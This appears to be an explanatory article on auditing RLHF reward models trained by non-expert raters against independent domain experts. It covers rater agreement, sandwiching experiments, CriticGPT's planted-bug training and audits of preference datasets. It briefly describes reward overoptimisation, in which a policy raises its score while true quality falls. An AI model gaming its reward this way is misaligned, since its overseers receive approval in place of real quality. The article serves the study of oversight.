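# Auditing reward models trained on non-expert labels against domain experts

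## What is a reward model, and who labels its training data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much a person would like the answer. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges because training a chatbot takes more judgments than they could afford to pay people for. The reward model usually learns from a smaller set of human judgments, and the people who supply them seldom have professional knowledge of the subject. A judgment made without that knowledge is a non-expert label, such as a crowd worker's choice between two replies about a drug interaction. An audit against domain experts compares the reward model's scores with the judgments of doctors, lawyers, programmers or other professionals who took no part in its training.

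### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first take a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

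The textbook example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise preferences (judgments of which of two answers is better), and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They built it from a language model by removing the final layer, which picks the next word, and having the model output a single number instead.

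In the last step, the policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point, to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

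Comparisons are easier to collect than scores out of ten because people do not share a scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise voting for the public website described in *Chatbot Arena* because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. But a comparison does not show whether either answer is right. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

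### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score *r* and makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.77 that a rater will pick A over B. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

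Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each labelled pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the rater picked A and 1.46 if the rater picked B, in which case the adjustment raises B's score relative to A's.

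If 100 people judged the same pair and 73 picked A, this procedure would settle on a score difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or almost exactly 1. The difference therefore predicts how raters would split, and its calculation does not include whether A is correct. In practice, the training data rarely records the full vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a single judgment per comparison as typical of large-scale RLHF, so a pair that would divide raters 55 to 45 enters the data as a plain win for one side. How close the split would be has to be estimated from similar pairs.

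### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test selected people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, but it did not test knowledge of medicine or law. When a request raised a conflict between aims, the labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user first while labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflects "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers who instructed them.

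The workforce was larger for NVIDIA's newer *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs, with three to five people judging each. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. But the largest part of the dataset, 18,638 general pairs, had no such requirement, and a science degree does not qualify someone to practise medicine. Whether a rater is a "non-expert" therefore depends on the question, and a software engineer is a non-expert when labelling a legal answer.

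Ordinary users are another source of labels. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The votes are mainly used for a public leaderboard, though Chiang and colleagues also planned to release more than 100,000 of them as a dataset. Commercial chatbots show their users similar choices. According to Lambert, some products use the results for training and others only for evaluation.

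Paid work on training data is shifting towards professionals. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes the earlier workforce as thousands of people at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI who wrote and scored chatbot answers. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor, one supplier, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

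The time a rater spends on each item depends heavily on the task. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took a median of 47 to 48 seconds per item, excluding idle pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to deliberately hard questions took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. The 29 professional annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, each made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could use any tools to check facts. A rater who spends 48 seconds can read two short replies and form an impression, but hardly has time to look up a dosage or a statute.

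### How often raters agree

Inter-rater agreement is the rate at which two raters give the same judgment on the same item. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, reached 77.3%. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers on that project did not do dramatically better. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and reached about 95% only where they had discussed the comparisons.

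Agreement is sometimes higher in later papers. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement was nearly 80% on 300 samples. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people could run the code they were judging. Two programmers with more than five years' experience agreed with the original users' votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Running the code gives everyone the same evidence, which probably increases agreement.

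Some of the disagreement between labelers arises because individuals are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They made the same choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the answers differed in how they used personal information, which is largely a matter of taste. Still, the result suggests that not every disagreement between two labelers is a difference of opinion.

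Current datasets often show much stronger agreement because of filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for their 40,476 pairs, but they computed it after keeping only the three labels that agreed best on each pair and discarding pairs where even those three differed widely. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series, reports that similar filtering raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. Agreement is lower for unfiltered preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a collection in which four people of differing expertise judged each pair. On about 39% of the MultiPref pairs, the raters favoured different answers and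 at least one had a strong preference.

Filtering out outliers suits a developer who wants clean training data, but it is a problem for an auditor because the discarded label may have come from the only rater who noticed a mistake. Wang and colleagues themselves list missed considerations among the likely causes of large disagreements.

### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *True quality* is how good an answer actually is, for example whether a dosage is safe, a contract clause would hold up, or a program works on unusual inputs. *Approval* is a hurried non-expert's judgment of the answer. *Predicted approval* is the reward model's estimate of that judgment, and the only one of the three that the policy receives during training.

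The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out labelled pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose judgments they were trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The models could predict a new labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller could.

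That is a good result for predicting approval, but it doesn't measure true quality. The fifth group were different people, but they were recruited the same way, given the same instructions and had the same gaps in their knowledge. Held-out labels from the same pool of raters can show only how well a model copies those raters. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pairs of medical answers, suppose the raters chose the worse answer 250 times. A reward model that reproduced all their choices would score 100% on the test, even though it was right about medicine only 75% of the time. A model that always favoured the better answer would score 75% and appear to be worse.

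Some public tests use correct answers instead of preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many reward models on two parts of one benchmark, one built on human preferences and the other on verifiable correctness. The two parts do not always rank models the same way. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored higher than Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B on preferences (65.3 to 59.2) but lower on correctness (60.4 to 64.1).

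Labels of "correct" need checking too. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ask a reward model to find the one good answer among four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. They verified the mathematics items by hand. For the items on factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer, and it received a label only when both agreed. A high score on the factual items therefore does not show that a reward model would agree with a doctor, only that it agrees with two language models.

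### Reward models that learn from other models

Some current reward models don't rely directly on a crowd of raters. A developer can give a general-purpose language model written instructions, a question and two answers, and ask which answer is better. In the 2025 ranking by Malik and colleagues, a prompted version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2, just ahead of a purpose-trained reward model with 76.7.

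Other reward models learn from labels produced by language models, mainly because these labels cost less. Lambert estimates that a single preference label costs $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. He describes human labels as noisy but fairly free of bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. The agreement figures in *TaP* are consistent with what he says about noise, since language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. This agreement can hide a shared error, because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

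Many training sets mix human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 26 million pairs. In the first stage, people checked a small portion of the labels, and language models labelled more pairs using the human judgments as examples. The second stage extended the collection to tens of millions of pairs with no human labelling. The human annotators could consult search engines and language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. Wang and colleagues forbade their annotators to use language models, but annotators may not obey such a ban. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media on OpenAI's paid raters under a headline accusing them of cheating with AI.

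An audit therefore has to begin by finding out where the labels came from. A reward model may favour an answer that physicians reject because lay raters missed a mistake, because a language model mislabelled the pair in their place, or because the reward model fitted sound labels poorly. Each cause needs a different fix, and outsiders will often lack the records to tell which one applies. Lambert notes that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

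## How does an audit against held-out experts work?

To separate the raters' mistakes from the reward model's own, an auditor needs the reward model, the experts, and people like the original raters to judge the same answers. The idea of placing a model between less and more knowledgeable people comes from related research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

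In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed practising alignment on models that already contained more knowledge of some subjects than some people have. Her main example was using GPT-3 to give health advice. She thought the model contained enough information about illness to give better advice than strangers on Reddit could, but by default it imitated a random internet user.

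She suggested "sandwiching" such a model between a group of people less capable than it at the task and a group more capable. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people with no medical training might question the model in many ways and accept only the advice it gave consistently, and doctors would check the advice they accepted.

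A commenter on the post wanted the experts to be "completely and totally absent from the training process", along with any data from them. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have emphasised this more. Sandwiching is practice for a future in which nobody knows enough to check the model, when a technique that depends on doctors' labels would be useless. An auditor of a reward model also needs this rule, because a doctor who helped make the training data would be checking their own work.

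### The first test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. In the full version of the design, non-experts work with a model until they believe it does the task reliably. Experts examine the model only after that, comparing it with one trained under their own supervision.

The experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams, some at professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes, too little time to read a whole story, so people who could otherwise have answered the questions became non-experts.

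Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
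| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model alone, but worse than the estimates for experts. These figures exclude one participant per task who did far better unaided than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these participants makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a model on questions with no known answer. Even with that feedback, when participants' combined MMLU vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

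### Later sandwiching studies

Newer results are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants did worse on MMLU questions when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can outperform both the person alone and the model alone, even if the person never learns to catch the model's mistakes.

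In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Talking to a language model raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Those who also received AI-written research advice scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Accepting every answer the model gave would have scored 75%.

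*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items with reliable reference answers. When raters saw candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Whether experts' accuracy would fall less is a separate question.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to software. Its system asks a non-expert a series of small multiple-choice questions and then writes a requirements document for a website. With GPT-5, the document contained 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after ordinary chat. But in the main experiments one language model played the user and another played the expert judge, so the result provides little evidence about people.

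*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to reward modelling. It examines whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels to a stronger model's answers after reading a critic's arguments about them. Like the other studies, it tests a way of improving supervision, whereas an audit measures what the reward model learned from the supervision it was given.

### The audit, step by step

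Applied to a reward model, the design has six steps:

1. Find out who labelled the training data, what instructions they followed and what tools they could use.
2. Fit the reward model to those labels, or take a finished one, and make no further changes to it.
3. Gather new questions from the experts' field and have a policy write two answers to each.
4. Ask the expert panel which answer is better, without showing them the reward model's scores.
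5. Ask new non-experts, recruited and instructed like the original raters, to judge the same pairs.
6. Score both answers with the reward model and compare its choices with those of the two groups.

The choice of pairs can greatly change an audit's result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two summaries by the same policy, to about 85%, for the most proficient comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. Much of the time, a reward model in use ranks answers from a single policy, so an audit that uses easy comparisons would overstate its accuracy. A small sample of pairs also leaves a wide margin of error.

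Experts should judge without seeing the reward model's scores, which could sway them. Under the STORM-AI guidelines for medical studies (*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI*), researchers should report whether the people setting the reference standard could see the AI's output. The guidelines use the term "review bias" for the distortion this can cause. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two annotators from a university counselling programme assessed 60 emotional-support replies without seeing the language models' ratings of them. The researchers had used one model's ratings to include enough replies of an uncommon type, but they hid those ratings from the annotators.

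Both groups also need the same instructions. If doctors judge safety while lay raters judge helpfulness, they may disagree even when they know the same facts. An audit of InstructGPT's reward model could easily have this problem, because the model's training labellers put helpfulness first. An auditor who wants the experts to apply a stricter professional standard can collect a second set of judgments under that standard.

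The experts must also be better judges than the model they are checking, which is no longer a safe assumption in every field. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with expert-validated errors, reports that models sometimes outperformed human experts on its adversarial medical questions.

### Why the same pairs need new non-expert labels

Suppose the reward model prefers an answer with a dangerous dosage, but the doctors reject it. The original training labels cover other answers, so new non-expert labels are needed to show how such raters would judge this one. If the new raters also prefer the dangerous answer, the original raters probably didn't know enough to catch the error, and more labels from similar people would repeat it. If the new raters reject it, the reward model failed to learn something its raters could have taught it, and more data or a better model might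 help.

Several people should judge each pair, because one careless vote can make a rater error look like a learning error. An auditor can then sort every pair by whether the raters matched the experts and whether the reward model matched the raters.

Without expert labels on these pairs, an auditor might use two figures that are easier to find. Suppose an earlier study found that raters agree with experts on 80% of pairs, and the developer's own test shows that the reward model agrees with raters on 85%. The reward model could then agree with experts on anywhere from 65% to 95% of pairs.

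To see why, assume that everyone must choose one of two answers. The raters depart from the experts on 20% of pairs, and the reward model departs from the raters on 15%. Let *x* be the share of pairs on which both happen. On those pairs the reward model ends up agreeing with the experts, because rejecting the raters' choice leaves only the experts' choice. It also agrees with them wherever neither departure happens, which is a share of 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 + *x*, or 0.65 + *x*. Adding the two shares gives

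$$\text{agreement with experts} = (0.65 + x) + x = 0.65 + 2x$$

The overlap *x* is between 0 and 0.15, since the reward model disagrees with the raters on only 15% of pairs. Agreement therefore ranges from 65% to 95%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, *x* is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 and agreement is 71%.

For 1,000 pairs, with "right" meaning that a choice matches the expert panel's, the three cases look like this:

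| | No overlap | Independent | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right, reward model agrees with them | 650 | 680 | 800 |
| Raters right, reward model departs from them | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Raters wrong, reward model agrees with them | 200 | 170 | 50 |
| Raters wrong, reward model departs from them | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| **Reward model right** | **650** | **710** | **950** |

The three reward models would look identical on the developer's test, but they should be treated differently. A perfect fit to the raters would bring any of them to exactly 80%, which would improve the first two and make the third much worse.

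In the independent case, the reward model is wrong on 290 pairs. The raters were right on 120 of these, so those errors arose in learning. The raters were also wrong on the other 170. The model learned at most 170 errors from its raters, because it could have chosen the same bad answer as they did for some other reason.

The 65% to 95% range also holds when people can declare a tie or choose among more than two answers, but the 71% figure does not. In these cases, a reward model that rejects the raters' choice may pick something the experts also reject, so independence would put agreement between 68% and 71%.

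Independence is a poor assumption anyway. In the data that Shi and colleagues collected, committees of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. So Sonnet was wrong on about 20% of the items the committee got right, but right on about 41% of those it got wrong. A reward model with that pattern would do better than independence predicts. But Sonnet had not learned from those raters' labels, and a reward model that had might repeat their mistakes much more often. Finding out whether it does requires expert labels on the same pairs.

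### What "held out" must exclude

In machine learning, a held-out test usually means one on items that the model did not see in training. An expert audit needs both unseen items and domain experts who did not label the training data. Ouyang and colleagues held out some of their labellers as well as items, but those labellers had no more expertise than the rest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same workforce that trained it.

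The panel must exclude anyone who wrote the training labels or their guidelines, because labellers can pick up mistakes from the people who instruct them. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, gave the labellers regular feedback and kept those who agreed with them often enough. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Training labellers this way is sensible for getting consistent data, but it makes the researchers a poor independent check. If they held a mistaken view of what makes a good summary, the labellers could have learned it from them and the reward model from the labellers. The researchers would then have counted the shared mistake as agreement. The same could happen with a doctor who wrote the guidelines for medical labels.

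The audit set must also exclude items from the training data, including reworded copies and other answers to the same questions. Shi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by keeping all items derived from shared content on the same side of their train-test split. Public exam questions add another risk, because the language model underneath a reward model may have been trained on online copies of the questions and their official answers before anyone collected preference labels.

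Expert labels can also leak into training through repeated use. A developer who trains ten reward models and keeps the one that best matches the panel has in effect trained on the panel's judgments, and needs new ones to evaluate that model. Even a few reference answers can help a model. When Bowman and colleagues put five solved MMLU questions in the model's prompt, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.9%. They called this five-question baseline "somewhat artificially strong" because it used correct answers from experts, though the examples may also have helped by showing the format.

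Experts must not see the reward model's score before they judge. Auditors should also hide the non-experts' choices and the names of the systems that wrote the answers, and put the two answers in random order. A related problem is that an expert may consult a chatbot while judging, and the chatbot may share the reward model's errors.

### How much of this researchers have done

No published study appears to have combined all the parts of such an audit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is the closest early precedent, because it compared labellers with researchers and trained a reward model on the labels. But the researchers had trained the labellers, and summarizing Reddit posts is not a profession with its own experts.

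In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate the same 200 supportive conversations. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the language models were more reliable than the crowd. An audit needs this three-way comparison, but the researchers prompted general-purpose language models instead of training a reward model on the crowd's labels, so their results can't show which errors a model would pick up from such a crowd.

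Benchmarks with expert labels supply another part of an audit. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience chose the better of two answers on six criteria. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, offered specialists $250 an hour and collected three judgments per example. Both measure how often a model's choices match the reference labels. But these benchmarks compare many models, each trained on different people's labels, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether to change the raters or the training.

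## What errors have raters left in training data?

An auditor can also check raters' labels without using a reward model, but needs a way to know which labels are wrong. In 2024, OpenAI solved that problem by paying people to plant errors in answers and then measuring who found them.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training.

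Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, they wrote the comment they would have left if they had caught it in a code review. They could run an existing critic model on the altered code, and the team asked for bugs that this critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Although the team did not strictly enforce this rule, the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

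The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own comments. Someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique found it. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it, much as in ChatGPT's training. When the team used only unaltered code, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests.

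### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques without help. They came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks.

The critic still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

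The planted bugs were on average more severe and harder to find than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself, so the team ran a second test on natural errors that an earlier contractor had noticed in unaltered answers. Contractors in this test preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons. OpenAI's announcement gives 63% for a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT, where the exact figure is 62.7%. Because a person had already caught every bug in the second test, it provides little evidence about natural errors that everyone had missed.

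### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT but more than the human reviewers. To adjust the balance, the team generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

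$$\text{reward model score} + k \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also include more invented ones. The team did not know which value of *k* would produce the best training labels. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and often deleted comments they disagreed with. Their critiques covered more real problems than those of unaided people and included fewer invented ones than CriticGPT's own. This is not yet enough to make such reviewers a reference standard.

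The critic also failed in one setting, where its critiques did not significantly help contractors. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem would pass the problem's tests, and they could not run the code. The team had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these results don't show what a critic can find today, but invented bugs remain a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested language models on correct and buggy programs from three benchmarks and found that more elaborate prompts can make them criticise correct code more. Trębacz, a co-developer of CriticGPT, reported in the 2025 talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that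 over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions measure approval but not missed bugs, because developers don't complain about bugs they haven't noticed.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them for tasks that did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

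The 24% applies only to the answers that the critic flagged, not to all the "flawless" data. Confirmed problems would make up about 7% of all the "flawless" answers if the critic had flagged 30% of them, and about 19% if it had flagged 80%. Any problems in unflagged answers would add to these figures.

The difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, either. The first figure covers only answers the critic flagged, which were probably worse on average than "flawless" answers in general. Reviewers might have marked down more than 6% of them even without critiques. The reviewers also read the critiques before rating, and some critiques contained invented problems. A reviewer who couldn't check a claim may have lowered the rating anyway. To separate these effects, the team could have had other contractors re-rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

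Still, the 6% is a reason to be wary of a common form of quality control, having a second contractor repeat the work. A developer who checked the "flawless" ratings this way would have found that about 94% of them held up. But the second contractor came from the same pool as the first and probably missed many of the same errors.

### Why the reviewers missed bugs

McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques to find out why they had caught so few of the planted bugs. They name three causes, starting with the one they think mattered most:

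1. The reviews were short. People made fewer comments than the models did, even with fifty minutes to spend.
2. Reviewers sometimes lacked the knowledge a task needed, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

This order is the team's judgment, not an experimental result, but it matters for an audit because hiring experts mainly addresses the second cause. A specialist who stops after two comments will also miss the third bug. If the expert panel gets an hour per answer and the non-experts get a minute, the audit will credit expertise for catching errors that anyone could have caught with more time. An auditor can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of time by giving some non-experts as much time as the experts.

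### Planted errors need checking too

Auditors could also use planted errors to test the expert panel. If an auditor adds 50 known errors to the answers and the doctors catch 40, they probably miss some real errors too. But the result holds only for errors like the planted ones. One version of CriticGPT learned to overlook many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

The labels in such test sets can also be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an audit of two public collections that pair correct programs with buggy ones. Of 1,027 distinct programs, 3.3% had the wrong label and another 27.2% did not compile, so a reviewer could reject them without understanding the bug. Most of the mislabeled programs had been labeled correct. One collection reused eight of these in many pairs, so they appeared 46 times in total. The tests released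 with that collection could not have caught these errors because each test defined a check but never ran it.

### Audits that use reward models as judges

Planting errors shows what raters can miss, but not how many mistakes a finished dataset contains. Re-labelling thousands of pairs by hand is expensive, so most audits of preference datasets have used models as judges.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They counted how many of eight reward models, all ranked highly on a public benchmark, agreed with each human label.

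| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

The first two rows are the basis for the paper's claim that over 25% of the dataset shows a high degree of unreliability.

This reasoning is circular. The committee's reward models were trained on other preference datasets, and their high benchmark scores showed agreement with more preference labels. Counting a human label as wrong because reward models disagree with it assumes that the models are right, which is what an audit should test. Using eight models helps only with errors they do not share. If all eight favored longer answers, their scores would all contradict a rater who had correctly chosen a shorter one. A developer who then reversed the label would train the next reward model toward the same bias.

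Yeh and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by having three people re-label 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. The fewer reward models agreed with the original label, the more often these annotators preferred the answer that the original rater had rejected. Some of the original labels were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original rater chose the reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Of the pairs where the whole committee and most of the annotators rejected the original label, 64% contained clear mistakes of this sort.

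Other cases had no right answer. In some, both replies were harmful or irrelevant, and the original raters had no way to record that. In others, the annotators disagreed because the question was a matter of taste. The annotators had only fair to moderate agreement, and they relied on their own sense of what was helpful and harmless. This kind of recheck can catch a reply that ignores the question, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong dosage.

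### Do the corrections help?

If the committee is right about the bad labels, fixing them should produce a better model. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models rejected and removed some of the other suspect pairs. A chatbot trained on the revised data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. But GPT-4o judged the responses, so models were used both to choose the changes and to evaluate them.

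*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which a model rejected 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% of those in OpenAI's Reddit summary data. Reversing those labels also improved the chatbots trained on them. In a larger comparison, however, reversing labels often did harm. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and used a separate reward model to score the resulting chatbots. One method had six reward models vote and treated a label as suspect if more than half rejected it:

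| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs gave the highest average score of any method on all four datasets. Reversing their labels beat keeping the original labels only on Anthropic-HH. If most suspect labels had been backwards, reversing them should have helped on every dataset. Many of the pairs were probably close calls or had two equally bad answers, and some of the original labels may have been right.

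A newer audit shows how much the count of errors depends on the judge. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that conflict with those on similar questions, then asked a language model to compare the two cases. In the test portion of Anthropic-HH, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. After two more models from other companies judged the same cases, at least two of the three models had confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three had confirmed 38.

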